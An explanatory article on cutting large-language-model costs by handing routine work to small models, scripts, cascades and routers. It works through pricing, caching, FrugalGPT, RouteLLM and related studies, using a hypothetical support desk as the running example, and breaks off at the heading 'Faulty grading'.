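# Delegating routine work from large language models to smaller models and scripts

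## Why large models hand routine work down, and what it costs

A large language model is a program trained on vast amounts of text to write, classify, summarise and answer questions. Developers charge for these models by the amount of input and output text, and a developer's most capable model can cost forty to eighty times as much as its smallest. Delegation here means passing some of the work from the expensive model (the "large model") to something cheaper, such as a small model or an ordinary program. A shop's support mail illustrates both why people delegate and how it can go wrong.

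Suppose a customer writes to a shop that her parcel has not arrived. A small model can probably recognise this as a delivery question and find the order number in her message. The rest needs no language model, since a few lines of ordinary code can look up the parcel the same way every time and put the expected date into a standard reply. Now suppose another customer returned one of two parcels, got a refund for the wrong one and is threatening to dispute the charge with her bank. A large model is probably worth its price here, because a good reply requires tact and depends on the returns policy and four earlier emails, and a bad one may cost the shop the whole order.

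Sorting looks like the dullest step, but it is also where a mistake does the most damage. Both mails may well open with "I'm writing about my order", and if the small model files the second one under "delivery", the customer gets a cheerful standard reply and the case never reaches the large model.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sells a small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, for this kind of work. Its product page, *Claude Haiku 5.5*, recommends the model for classification, request routing and live support, with a larger model planning the work and handing over subtasks. The page is the seller's own account, and it doesn't state how often Haiku misfiles an email. On harder work, Haiku does much worse than the mid-sized Sonnet 5.5. Anthropic's own scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, were 39.2% for Haiku 5.5 and 70.6% for Sonnet 5.5, according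 to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Launches Claude Haiku 5.5, Cutting The Cost Of Its Smallest Model*.

It is unclear how much office work resembles the first mail and how much resembles the second. *Doing More with Less*, a survey of routing methods by Varangot-Reille, Bouvard and colleagues, claims only that using one general model for every query can cost too much on the simple ones. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper from the chip maker NVIDIA, goes further. It argues that small models should be the default because most subtasks in deployed agents (systems in which a model takes a series of steps and uses tools) are repetitive and narrow. NVIDIA has a commercial interest in how companies run models, and its claim about most subtasks is a judgement that a shop would have to test on its own mail.

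### The forms of delegation

The simplest form of delegation is choosing among models that already exist. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) distinguishes two ways of doing this. In routing, a component called the router picks one model based on the request. In cascading, a small model answers first, and the system passes the request to a larger one only if the answer looks inadequate, which is called escalation. A cascade can use the small model's answer to decide whether a larger model is needed, while a router has to estimate the difficulty from the request alone. However, the operator of a cascade pays for the small model's answer even when the system discards it.

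Alternatively, the large model can write a script that runs without any further model calls. The parcel lookup is the obvious candidate. The shop pays for the model to write the script once, and each later run costs next to nothing, as long as the task still has the form the script was written to handle.

A third option is distillation. The shop logs, say, 20,000 emails with the category the large model gave each one, then trains a small model to reproduce those categories. The small model does only this job, and it learns any mistakes in the logged categories.

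Finally, a model can keep control of a task but give one part to a subagent, another model instance that reports back. In the disputed-refund case, the large model might have a small one summarise the customer's earlier emails before writing the reply. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* treats this as one model using another as a tool, and adds that plain controller code can assign the work just as well. Most real systems mix these forms. For a single email, a script may do the lookup, a router may do the sorting, and a subagent may write the summary.

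Delegating work to smaller models and scripts differs from "mixture-of-experts", a way of building a single model from many sub-networks. A small gating component activates a few of the sub-networks for each piece of text. Qwen3 235B-A22B, a model from Alibaba, has 235 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts in training) and uses about 22 billion of them at a time. This saves computing, but the customer still buys one model at one price, and cannot replace a sub-network with a script or send it only the easy mails. Moslem and Kelleher make the same distinction in their survey, which covers independently trained models with the router as a separate layer on top.

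### Tokens, prices and the prompt cache

Model developers bill by the token, a fragment of text that is often a short word or part of a longer one. Anthropic's *Pricing* page puts an average web page of 10 kilobytes at about 2,500 tokens, or roughly four characters per token. Input (everything the model receives, including instructions and earlier messages), cached input and output have separate rates. OpenAI calculates its charges the same way, multiplying the number of tokens of each kind by its rate and adding the results.

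These were Anthropic's list prices in November 2026 for its small model and for Opus 5.5, which it sells for long coding tasks and knowledge work, in dollars per million tokens:

| | Opus 5.5 | Haiku 5.5, prompts up to 100,000 tokens | Haiku 5.5, longer prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 4.00 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Output | 20.00 | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| Writing to the cache (5 minutes) | 5.00 | 0.125 | 0.625 |
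| Reading from the cache | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The large model costs 40 times as much for ordinary prompts and 8 times as much for very long ones. Fable 5.2, a step above Opus, costs $8 and $40, so the most expensive model costs 80 times as much as the cheapest. OpenAI's prices have the same spread. Its *Flagship models* price list has GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 and $40, while the small GPT-6 Luna costs $0.10 and $0.50, according to the software developer Simon Willison (Willison 2026, in *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*).

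A support reply might use 3,000 tokens of input (instructions, returns policy, the customer's email and order data) and 400 tokens of output. On Opus 5.5, the input costs $0.012 and the output $0.008, for a total of $0.02. On Haiku 5.5, the same number of tokens costs $0.0005.

Prompt caching lowers this cost considerably. It stores the model's processing of a prompt's opening text, so later requests that begin with the same text cost less. If 2,500 of the 3,000 input tokens are instructions and policy that never change, a cached reply on Opus costs about $0.0105 instead of $0.02, apart from the occasional cost of rewriting the cache. A five-minute cache pays for itself after one reuse and a one-hour cache after two. Anthropic also takes 50% off batches of requests that can wait, and the two discounts combine. A shop that can wait to answer its mail may therefore cut its large-model bill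 by half or more without delegating anything, so a fair estimate of what delegation saves starts from that lower bill.

Caching also reduces the savings from handing a long case to a smaller model. Once a customer's history is in Opus's cache, rereading it costs $0.20 per million tokens, while Haiku has no cached copy and costs $0.10 per million to read it. For that part of the bill, Opus costs twice as much as Haiku instead of 40 times as much.

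Handing down a step that produces a lot of text saves far more than handing down one that mostly rereads, because output costs much more per token than cached input. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) broke down the spending of coding agents at the list prices of Kimi K3, an open-weight model. At the low thinking setting, cached input made up 89.9% of the tokens and 26.8% of the cost, while output made up 3.6% of the tokens and 53.6% of the cost.

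### Why the list price misleads

Haiku 5.5 shows how much the saving on a bill can differ from the cut in the listed price. It costs 90% less per token than its predecessor, Haiku 4.5, for prompts up to 100,000 tokens, but Anthropic estimates the average saving at about 75%, according to Free Press Journal. Part of the difference comes from longer prompts, for which the price fell only 50%. Another part comes from a new tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. Willison counted the tokens in the same long prompt for both models and got about 1.25 times as many with Haiku 5.5.

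Hidden reasoning can change the cost much more. Many current models produce intermediate text before the visible answer, and developers charge for it as output. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found that reasoning tokens made up a median of 94.7% of the cost across runs with reasoning switched on, and considers this wasteful for retrieval, routing, formatting and short answers. These are the steps a shop would want to delegate. Willison asked Haiku 5.5 to draw a pelican on a bicycle in graphics code. The drawing cost 0.09 cents at the lowest effort setting and 3.4 cents at the highest, which is more than the two-cent support reply from Opus.

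Such reversals are fairly common. In *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran eight reasoning models on nine kinds of task. In 21.8% of the comparisons between two models, the one with the lower list price cost more in total, in the worst case by a factor of 28. Moon (2026) reports in *The Price of Thinking* that a later version of the paper raised the share to about one in three of 336 comparisons.

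The price per call varies even for one model at one setting. Moon tested Claude Sonnet 5 on thirty problems from AIME 2026, a mathematics contest for school students, running each problem five times. At the default effort setting, the median call cost $0.041 and the most expensive cost $0.533. Any single price per call is therefore an average that someone has to measure on the requests in question.

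### The total cost of a request

A cheap wrong answer can cost more than an expensive right one, and comparing them requires a price for the mistake. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, supply the formula. Without their extra charge for waiting time, it reads:

> total cost per request = computing cost + (share of wrong answers × loss per wrong answer)

Computing cost here has to cover everything the system runs to produce the answer, including the router, failed attempts and checks. Leaving out waiting time is reasonable for mail but less so for live chat, where a slow large model is less appealing.

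The loss per wrong answer is what the organisation would pay to avoid one error. For medical diagnosis, Zellinger and Thomson multiply a malpractice payout of $500,000 by the chance that a diagnostic error leads to a suit. They use rough figures of one suit per 100,000 diagnoses, two thirds of suits involving a real error, and one error per 100 diagnoses. These give a chance of 1 in 1,500 and a loss of about $333 per error. The estimate counts only lawsuits, so it leaves out harm to patients who never sue. At a support desk, the loss would be $2 if a wrong reply led to a second email and five minutes of work for a clerk paid $24 an hour.

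Losses of that size can make the model with the lower price more expensive overall. In Moon's test, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra solved 28 of the 30 contest problems at $0.023 per call, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved all 30 at $0.216. Fable cost almost nine times as much per correct answer, but with these figures in the formula, it becomes the cheaper choice once a wrong answer costs more than about $2.90. That threshold is only an illustration, because with one attempt at each of 30 problems, Terra could easily have made no errors or five instead of two.

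Zellinger and Thomson conclude that anyone automating meaningful human work should usually use the most powerful model available. On hard mathematics questions, the large model alone beat most arrangements that tried a smaller model first once an error cost more than $0.10, and almost any human clean-up would cost more than that. But they used the most difficult level of their benchmark, where weaker models fail often. A routine question such as "Where is my parcel?" is far easier. The formula favours delegating those steps where the small model makes nearly as few mistakes as the large one.

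Retrying a small model to make up for its errors can cost more than a simple estimate suggests. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) divides the cost of one attempt by the chance of success, so a $0.001 call that succeeds half the time yields a right answer for $0.002 on average. This assumes that the attempts are independent. Zellinger and Thomson object that repeated attempts at the same question do not reliably produce a correct answer, and a small model that gets an email wrong once may well get it wrong again. A person or program also has to identify which attempt was right.

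### An invented workload

A hypothetical support desk handles 100,000 requests a month. A large-model call costs $0.02 and a small-model call costs $0.001. Computing would cost $2,000 a month if the large model handled every request and $100 if the small model did.

The large-model figure matches the cost of the uncached Opus 5.5 reply above and assumes almost no hidden reasoning. A thousand reasoning tokens would double it. The small-model figure is twice the cost at Haiku's list price, which allows for about a thousand reasoning tokens.

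The most that delegation can save on computing is thus $1,900 a month, or 1.9 cents per request. Whether the desk keeps that money depends on how many more wrong answers the small model gives:

| Loss per wrong answer | Extra wrong answers a month that cancel the saving |
|---|---|
| $0.10 | 19,000 |
| $2 | 950 |
| $20 | 95 |

If each error costs $2, the small model stops saving money once it gets just under one more request in a hundred wrong than the large model does. A desk that sends only its 70,000 routine mails to the small model would pay $670 for computing and could make 665 extra errors before losing the savings. It would be more likely to stay below that limit because the large model would still handle the hard cases.

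The desk might instead have the large model check all of the small model's drafts. The checker reads the original 3,000 tokens plus the 400-token draft and returns a verdict of perhaps 50 tokens, which costs $0.0146 at Opus prices. The bill for all 100,000 requests comes to $1,560, not counting rewrites of bad replies, and most of the saving is gone. Checking one draft in twenty costs only $73 a month and gives a decent estimate of the error rate, but the other nineteen are sent unchecked.

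## FrugalGPT and the cascade from cheap to expensive models

In a cascade, a program called a scorer rates each of the small model's drafts, which costs much less than having the large model check them all. Only emails with poorly rated drafts go to the large model. If the scorer can tell good drafts from bad ones, the desk pays large-model prices for perhaps a fifth of its mail.

The cascade is older than language models, and researchers had already used it for tasks such as face detection. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *FrugalGPT*, adapted it to language models that companies sell by the call. *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (2026), which proposes a rival method, credits *FrugalGPT* with pioneering this use. *FrugalGPT*'s example was also a customer-service desk, which received 360,000 questions a month. Answering them all with GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, would have cost about $21,200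 a month, or six cents a question.

### How FrugalGPT works

FrugalGPT consists of an ordered list of models, a scorer, and an acceptance threshold for every model except the last. The first model answers the question. The scorer reads the question and the answer and returns a number between 0 and 1. If the number is above that model's threshold, the user gets the answer. Otherwise, the next model answers the question, and its answer is scored the same way. If the process reaches the last model, the user gets its answer regardless of quality.

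The scorer is a version of DistilBERT, a language model far smaller than any on the list. Chen and colleagues trained it to estimate whether a proposed answer was correct, using questions with known answers.

An optimiser searches for the list of models and the thresholds that get the most training questions right while keeping the average cost per question within a budget. That cost includes every model call up to the accepted answer. The experiments used twelve models from five companies, which allows 1,320 ordered lists of three, each with its own range of thresholds. To shorten the search, the optimiser skips lists whose models rarely disagree, since a model that repeats the previous one's answers adds only cost. It also estimates the results of most settings from a few measured ones.

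In one test, models classified news headlines by whether they implied a rising, falling or flat gold price, or none of these. With a budget of one fifth of GPT-4's cost, the optimiser chose a cascade of GPT-J, then J1-Large, then GPT-4. The cascade accepted an answer from GPT-J if it scored above 0.96, and one from J1-Large if it scored above 0.37. It cost 80% less than GPT-4 alone and was 1.5% more accurate. It could beat GPT-4 because, on about 6% of all headlines, a given cheap model was right where GPT-4 was wrong.

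With the budget set just high enough to match the best single model, the savings were as follows:

| Task | Size of dataset | Best single model | Saving at equal accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold price from headlines | 10,000 | GPT-4 | 98.3% |
| Whether a legal sentence overrules an earlier case | 2,400 | GPT-4 | 73.3% |
| Reading comprehension | 7,982 | GPT-3 | 59.2% |

These figures are based on prices from March 2023, when GPT-4 cost 150 times as much as GPT-J for input. That price ratio is almost four times the one between Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. The 98% figure that later papers tend to quote comes from a task with only four possible answers.

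The budget also excludes the cost of labelling examples and training the scorer. Chen and colleagues say that the training questions must resemble the later ones, and that the upfront cost is worthwhile when there are more later questions than training questions. A support desk would need someone to mark many replies as right or wrong, which takes more judgement than labelling headlines about gold.

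### The break-even point

A cascade pays for the small model and the check on every request, and for the large model only on the share it escalates:

> cost per request = small-model cost + checking cost + (escalated share × large-model cost)

This is less than the cost of using the large model for everything as long as

> escalated share < 1 − (small-model cost + checking cost) / large-model cost

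On the invented workload, the small model costs $0.001 per request, the check $0.0005, and the large model $0.02. The cascade therefore saves money as long as the desk escalates less than 92.5% of its emails (1 − 0.0015/0.02). If it escalates 20%, the average request costs $0.0055 and the monthly bill falls from $2,000 to $550. On computing costs alone, the cascade would still save a little if nine emails in ten needed the large model, but those customers would wait for two models instead of one.

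Having the large model check the drafts is more expensive, at $0.0146 per draft. The limit then drops to 22%, and escalating 20% of the mail saves only $40 a month. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma, 2026) works through a similar case with hypothetical prices and traffic. In its calculations, replacing a light automatic check with a mid-priced judge model reduces the saving from almost tenfold to less than twofold.

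Prompt caching also narrows the gap. With a cached large-model reply at $0.0105, the same cascade saves $690 a month instead of $1,450.

The break-even rule can mislead when a cascade has more than two models. Elbakoury and colleagues give an example with models that cost 1, 2 and 100 per call. The cheapest settles only 10% of requests, and the rule requires at least half to justify placing it before the middle model. But if the middle model's scorer would reject that same 10%, removing the cheapest model sends those requests to the most expensive one and raises the average cost per request from 12.8 to 22. FrugalGPT avoids this error by comparing the costs of whole lists of models.

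### Wrong answers that never escalate

The total-cost formula also includes the loss from wrong answers. Suppose the large model errs on 2% of requests and the cascade on 4%. The cascade then saves $1,450 a month but makes 2,000 more errors, so it loses money overall if each error costs more than about $0.73. At the earlier estimate of $2 per error, the extra errors would cost the desk $4,000 a month.

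All of these extra errors come from answers that the scorer accepted, because an escalated email gets the same large-model answer it would have got without a cascade. If the large model gets 6% of the 20,000 escalated emails wrong, those 1,200 errors would have happened anyway. The cascade's other 2,800 errors are among the 80,000 accepted answers, where the large model would have made only 800. The desk therefore needs to know the error rate among accepted answers, here 3.5%, which it can estimate by having someone read a sample.

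The 6% is higher than the large model's average because escalated requests tend to be harder. In a preliminary test by Elbakoury and colleagues on 1,319 school mathematics questions, the stronger of two models got 2.1% of all questions wrong but 5.9% of those the checker had rejected at the first stage.

A polite reply with a delivery date may well score highly even when the customer is disputing a refund, because it looks like a good answer to a question about an order. Nobody at the desk would know anything had gone wrong until the customer wrote again. Raising the threshold would catch some of these replies but also escalate more good ones.

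### Calibration and discrimination

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) claims that whether a cascade is viable depends entirely on calibration. A score is calibrated if it matches how often the answers are right, so about 90% of answers scored 0.9 are correct. If the score is badly calibrated, the cascade may send too many easy cases to the larger model or leave hard ones with the smaller model without any warning.

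That claim is too strong, because a perfectly calibrated score can be useless. Elbakoury and colleagues imagine a small model that is right 90% of the time, a large one that is right 99% of the time, and a scorer that gives every answer from the small model 0.9. The score is accurate on average but doesn't show which answers are wrong. The operator can only escalate at random, and would have to send 88.9% of requests to the large model to get 98% of all requests right. At the support desk's prices, that saves $72 out of $2,000.

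This scorer lacks discrimination, meaning that right answers do not score higher than wrong ones. With good discrimination, a cascade can work even if the calibration is poor. For example, halving every score and every threshold would not change any of the cascade's decisions. FrugalGPT's optimiser chose the threshold of 0.37 using the training questions, so it need not mean that the cascade accepts answers with only a 37% chance of being right. Calibration matters more when an operator has no labelled examples and has to pick a threshold by reasoning about probabilities. Either way, a new returns policy could make the old threshold a poor one.

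Escalating a query helps only if the next model does better, so a cascade can waste money even when its score separates right answers from wrong ones. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (2026) found that using confidence scores escalates many queries that later models also get wrong. Each of these escalations adds the full price of another call without improving the answer.

Some cascades avoid training a scorer. *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* describes AutoMix, which relies on self-verification, and agreement-based cascading, which compares several answers and escalates when they differ. If all the answers come from one small model, agreement probably does little to rule out a mistake that the model makes every time. Generating several answers also costs more. Three small-model answers per email would lower the desk's break-even limit to 85%, even if comparing them cost nothing.

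Where possible, checking an answer against a source seems much safer than asking for a confidence rating. In a test that Elbakoury and colleagues report, 80.56% of the answers that a paid checker accepted with a confidence of at least 90 were wrong. A program that compared answers with the supplied source accepted only 26.56% of the first model's answers, but none of those were wrong. The test used very small models and generated questions, so the percentages are a poor guide to what a support desk would see. Still, a support desk could use a similar check, with a script that compares the date in a reply with the date in the order system. A script that checked only whether the reply contained a valid date would miss wrong dates in the correct format.

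### Cluster, Route, Escalate

In *Cluster, Route, Escalate*, Moslem, Kacmajor and colleagues (2026) sort requests before a model answers them, so that fewer small-model answers are discarded. Their system groups similar training questions into clusters and records each model's failure rate and computing time on each cluster. It then assigns each cluster to the model that best balances errors against time, within a budget.

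Questions in clusters where small models usually fail go straight to a stronger model. When a cheaper model answers, a scorer uses the question, the answer and the answer's length to estimate the probability that the answer is acceptable. If the probability is below 0.5, the question is escalated. The scorer is a small classifier, as in FrugalGPT, and its training requires only examples marked right or wrong.

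The system is for organisations that run open-weight models on their own hardware, so it measures cost in time instead of API prices. The tests covered telecommunications mathematics (TeleMath), multiple-choice questions about telecommunications (TeleQnA) and the AIME mathematics contest. Huawei Ireland funded the work, and several of the authors are at Huawei Research. These are the results on one A100 chip per model, with accuracy followed by time per output token:

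| Test | Strong model alone | Cluster, Route, Escalate | FrugalGPT, rebuilt for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeleMath | 67.3%, 29.0 ms | 67.4%, 21.5 ms | 54.8%, 22.8 ms |
| TeleQnA | 76.6%, 30.0 ms | 75.1%, 24.1 ms | 70.1%, 24.9 ms |
| AIME | 84.9%, 37.0 ms | 85.1%, 20.1 ms | not tested |

The FrugalGPT column comes from a competing team's reimplementation. It scored low on TeleMath because its cascades accepted most answers from a first model that got more than half the questions wrong. On TeleQnA, its scorers did so well on the training answers that the cascade appeared to beat the strong model, but this result did not hold on new questions.

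The saving on TeleMath is smaller than it appears in the table, because time per token does not account for the length of an answer. A complete request took 194 seconds with the cascade and 214 with the strong model alone, a difference that could be due to chance. Another model in the pool, Gemma 4 26B with reasoning switched off, got 66.3% right in 36 seconds per request. The cascade also kept three chips loaded, while a single model needs one.

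A model runs faster per token on a small batch of questions than on the whole test, so the measurement favours a system that splits the questions up. When Moslem and colleagues priced both systems the same way, the saving per token fell from 26% to between 7% and 12%. They accept that an operator may prefer a single model if one is accurate and cheap enough. The case for the cascade is stronger on AIME, where a complete request took 363 seconds instead of 667.

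To find out how much the scorer contributed, Moslem and colleagues compared it with escalating the same number of answers at random:

| Test | No escalation | Random | Scorer | Escalate everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeleMath | 58.9% | 62.5% | 64.2% | 69.1% |
| TeleQnA | 66.6% | 70.5% | 73.5% | 76.8% |
| AIME | 74.0% | 77.0% | 83.1% | 85.8% |

The scorer clearly beat random escalation on TeleQnA and AIME, but the difference on TeleMath could be due to chance. On AIME, escalating the longest answers did just as well, at 84.1%. This would not help on TeleQnA, where the answers are all short and their length is almost no use for deciding which to escalate.

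At the three tighter budgets on TeleMath, more than 80% of the answers that the scorer escalated were wrong. But it escalated only about half of the wrong answers and accepted the rest. Performance on new questions could be worse, because the team used the test answers to decide when to stop training the scorer.

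## RouteLLM and routers that choose before any answer exists

A router avoids a cascade's double calls, but it has to predict how well a model will answer before any answer exists.

Ong, Almahairi and colleagues (2024), in *RouteLLM*, trained routers to make this prediction from human votes. The votes came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people ask a question, read answers from two anonymous models and pick the better one or declare a tie. The team, from UC Berkeley and the software companies Anyscale and Canva, used about 65,000 of these votes. They kept each question and its result but not the answers, because a router has to choose a model before any answer exists.

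The contests involved 64 models, and each pair appeared, on average, in fewer than 0.1% of them. To get enough votes, Ong and colleagues sorted the models into ten tiers by their Arena scores. They counted every model in the top two tiers as "strong" and every model in the third as "weak", so they could train the router on contests between any strong model and any weak one.

### From votes to a choice

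For each question, the router estimates the probability that the strong model would beat the weak one. If the estimate reaches a threshold set by the operator, the question goes to the strong model. Otherwise, it goes to the weak one. A higher threshold saves more money because fewer questions go to the strong model.

Of the four designs in *RouteLLM*, matrix factorisation did best on open-ended questions. It comes from recommendation systems, which describe each viewer and each film by a list of numbers and combine the two lists to predict a rating. Here, a question and a model take the place of the viewer and the film:

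1. An embedding model turns the question into a list of numbers, with similar lists for questions of similar meaning.
2. A trained layer converts this list to the same length as the lists that the router has learned for the strong and the weak model.
3. The router multiplies the question's list by a model's list, entry by entry, and adds up the products with learned weights. The result is that model's score on the question.
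4. The router subtracts the weak model's score from the strong model's and converts the difference into a probability.

In symbols, with *q* for the question's list and *m* for the model's:

> score(model, question) = w · (m × (Wq + b))
>
> probability that the strong model wins = 1 / (1 + e^−(strong score − weak score))

Training adjusts the model lists and the values of *w*, *W* and *b* until the probabilities fit the recorded votes as well as possible. If the strong model scores 1.2 on a question and the weak one 0.4, the difference of 0.8 gives a probability of 69%. The question goes to the strong model if the threshold is 60%, and to the weak one if it is 75%.

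The simplest of the other designs, similarity-weighted ranking, needs no training. For each new question, it estimates how strong the two kinds of model are from past votes, giving more weight to votes on similar questions. The remaining two designs are text classifiers. One is built on BERT, a small language model from 2018, and the other on the much larger Llama 3 8B.

### The random mix

Ong and colleagues measure a router by how much of the difference between the two models it makes up, which they call the performance gap recovered:

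> performance gap recovered = (router score − weak score) / (strong score − weak score)

A router that sends everything to the weak model recovers 0%, and one that sends everything to the strong model recovers 100%. A router that sends a random 30% of requests to the strong model recovers 30% on average. Every router therefore has to beat random routing with the same share of strong-model calls.

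Suppose the small model at the support desk gets 90% of its 100,000 monthly requests right and the large one 98%. A router sends 30% of the mail to the large model and gets 95% right overall:

| Arrangement | Sent to large model | Correct | Gap recovered | Computing cost a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model only | 0% | 90% | 0% | $100 |
| Random mix | 30% | 92.4% | 30% | $670 |
| Router | 30% | 95% | 62.5% | $670 |
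| Random mix | 62.5% | 95% | 62.5% | $1,288 |
| Large model only | 100% | 98% | 100% | $2,000 |

The router performs as well as a random mix that costs almost twice as much, so it has clearly learned something about the mail. But compared with using the large model alone, it saves $1,330 and makes 3,000 more errors, so the desk loses money by using it if an error costs more than 44 cents on average.

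### What RouteLLM saved

The main experiments used GPT-4 as the strong model and Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight model from Mistral, as the weak one. At 2024 prices, GPT-4 cost about $24.70 per million tokens and Mixtral $0.24. These are the shares of questions that had to go to GPT-4 to recover half the gap:

| Test | Random mix | Best router, votes only | Best router, added data |
|---|---|---|---|
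| MT Bench (160 open-ended questions) | 49.0% | 25.3% | 13.4% |
| MMLU (14,042 multiple-choice questions) | 50.1% | 45.0% | 35.4% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 50.0% | 53.6% | 33.6% |

Routers trained only on votes did about as well as chance on MMLU and slightly worse than chance on GSM8K, probably because Arena users seldom ask such questions. For MMLU, Ong and colleagues added about 1,500 similar questions with known answers, less than 2% of the training data, and every router improved. For the other two tests, they added about 120,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4, which cost around $700. A support desk would probably also need to include some of its own mail in the training data.

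Larger routers were not reliably better. On MT Bench, the BERT classifier trained on votes alone had to send 78% of questions to GPT-4, far more than the random mix, while matrix factorisation needed to send only 25%. The Llama classifier did best on GSM8K, but only when trained with the added data.

Ong and colleagues report savings of up to 3.66 times, measured by comparing the router's GPT-4 calls with those of the random mix. The bill on MT Bench would be about seven times lower than with GPT-4 alone, but the random mix would already have halved it. The router scored 8.8, or 95% of GPT-4's 9.3, but Mixtral alone must have scored about 8.3, or 89%. On MMLU, the router had to send 70% of questions to GPT-4 to recover 80% of the gap, while the random mix had to send 80%.

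### RouterArena

By 2025, there were enough routers on offer that choosing among them had become a problem in itself. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *RouterArena*, compared three commercial and nine open ones on 8,400 questions from 44 subject categories. They rated difficulty by running 42 models on every question. A question was hard if at most four models got it right and easy if at least 20 did. These are some of the results:

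| Router | How it chooses | Accuracy | Accuracy on hard questions | Cost per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI's own router, OpenAI models only | 74.0% | 27.5% | $14.02 |
| Azure Model Router | Commercial, from Microsoft | 68.1% | 17.9% | $0.54 |
| Not Diamond | Commercial | 68.0% | 15.1% | $9.34 |
| MIRT-BERT | Matches question traits to model abilities | 66.9% | 7.1% | $0.15 |
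| MLP | Small neural network | 61.6% | 4.6% | $4.83 |
| KNN | Looks up the most similar past questions | 58.7% | 4.5% | $4.27 |
| GraphRouter | Neural network on a graph | 57.0% | 2.4% | $0.34 |
| RouteLLM | Strong or weak model | 47.0% | 2.0% | $0.27 |

KNN, about the simplest router possible, was slightly more accurate than the elaborate GraphRouter but much more expensive. The comparison is limited evidence about routing methods, however, because each router chose from its own set of models. RouterDC, another open router, got only 32.0% right, but it could choose no model larger than 8 billion parameters.

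DeepSeek's chat model, one of the models MIRT-BERT could choose, answered 66.9% of the questions correctly by itself, the same as the router. MIRT-BERT may still have saved money, but Lu and colleagues do not give the cost of using the DeepSeek model for everything. RouteLLM scored 47.0%, the same as its weak model, Mixtral, did alone, which suggests that the router sent nearly every question to Mixtral. In a separate ranking, Lu and colleagues list RouteLLM at 62.2%, with a cost score that works out at about $4.90 per 1,000 questions. They do not explain the difference, but a lower threshold could produce it.

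How routers rank depends on how much the buyer cares about cost. GPT-5 ranked first of the twelve routers when Lu and colleagues weighted accuracy a hundred times as heavily as cost, but last when they weighted the two equally. Most routers cost about as much as their best model and were about as accurate, because they used that model too often. The best savings came from vLLM-SR and CARROT, two open routers that cost about 35% less than their best model and lost less than 2% in accuracy.

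Many routers also changed their choice when Lu and colleagues reworded a question. The researchers deliberately replaced or misspelt nearly every word, so the wording of ordinary customer mail would probably change fewer choices. RouteLLM came first on this measure, but a router that nearly always picks the same model would do well on it even if it chose badly.

### Choosing the length of the answer

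All of these routers assume a model has one price and one quality for a given question. *R2-Router* (Xue, Lou and colleagues, 2026) also lets the router choose the length of the answer. A strong model told, for example, to "use at most 100 tokens" may cost no more than a weak model that writes at length, and may give a better answer.

To train the router, Xue and colleagues collected answers from 15 open models to about 31,000 questions, at 16 length settings from 10 tokens to no stated limit. A judge model rated each answer between 0 and 1. For a new question, the router predicts the rating of every model at every length and picks the combination with the highest value of

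> (1 − λ) × predicted quality − λ × cost

where the operator sets λ between 0 and 1 according to how much cost matters. R2-Router reached an average quality of 0.8 at a quarter to a fifth of what the other routers needed. Xue and colleagues also tried simply telling the models under the other routers to be concise. R2-Router still matched the best single model at 25% of its cost, while CARROT needed 68%.

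On *RouterArena*'s combined measure of accuracy and cost, R2-Router scored 71.6, against 66.9 for MIRT and 63.9 for CARROT. Part of that lead may come from newer models, since R2-Router could use Gemini 2.5, while CARROT's score is unchanged from the original ranking, where it chose among older models. Jiarong Xing of Rice University is an author of both the *RouterArena* and R2-Router papers.

The support desk would save less, because much of its bill is for input. If a shorter reply still answered the customer, cutting an Opus reply from 400 tokens to 100 would lower its cost from $0.02 to $0.014, or 30%. With the instructions and policy cached, the cost would fall from $0.0105 to $0.0045, or about 57%.

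### Small models as routers

A general-purpose small model can also route requests without being trained for the task. In *Evaluating Small Language Models for Front-Door Routing*, Johnson and Lee (2026) asked models to sort requests into six types, such as simple code or complex reasoning. A lookup table would then select the model for each type. This design lets a person read the label, see why a request went to a particular model, and change the table.

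The best model with 1 to 4 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-3B, labelled 79% of requests correctly and typically took about a second. Johnson and Lee had decided in advance to require 85% accuracy and at least 95% of responses within two seconds. No model met both conditions. The far larger DeepSeek-V3 reached 83% but was too slow. With only 60 different prompts, the difference between 79% and 85% is three or four prompts, so the test is too small to show whether small models are good enough. It also didn't measure whether a correct label leads to a better answer.

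Johnson and Lee count the cost per request as zero because the model runs on the operator's own hardware. They put the rent for the chip at about $0.75 an hour, which comes to $540 a month if it runs around the clock. That would take more than a quarter of the support desk's maximum saving of $1,900. The routers in *RouteLLM* cost between $3 and $39 per million requests, but only if the machine is always busy.

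*IntroLM* (Hosseini Kasnavieh, Haffari and colleagues, 2026) instead bases the choice on the small model's internal state after it has processed the whole prompt but before it writes anything. IntroLM adds a special marker to the end of the prompt, and a small classifier uses the model's internal state at that marker to estimate how likely the model is to answer correctly. Extra trained weights apply only at the marker, so they don't change the model's answers. If the estimate is high enough, the small model writes the answer, reusing the processing it has already done. Otherwise, the large model starts from the beginning.

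Given one question that the small model, Qwen3-8B, would get right and one it would get wrong, IntroLM scored the first higher about 90% of the time, compared with about 76% for a conventional classifier. In routing tests, IntroLM needed up to 50% fewer large-model calls for the same reliability. For those tests, Hosseini Kasnavieh and colleagues assumed that the large model is always right, which makes every escalation look useful.

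IntroLM seems well suited to long prompts. The BERT-style classifiers common in routing accept only about 512 tokens, while the desk's requests run to 3,000 with the policy and order data. However, IntroLM requires access to the small model's internal state, so it works with an open-weight model on the desk's own hardware but not with Haiku.

### Faulty grading

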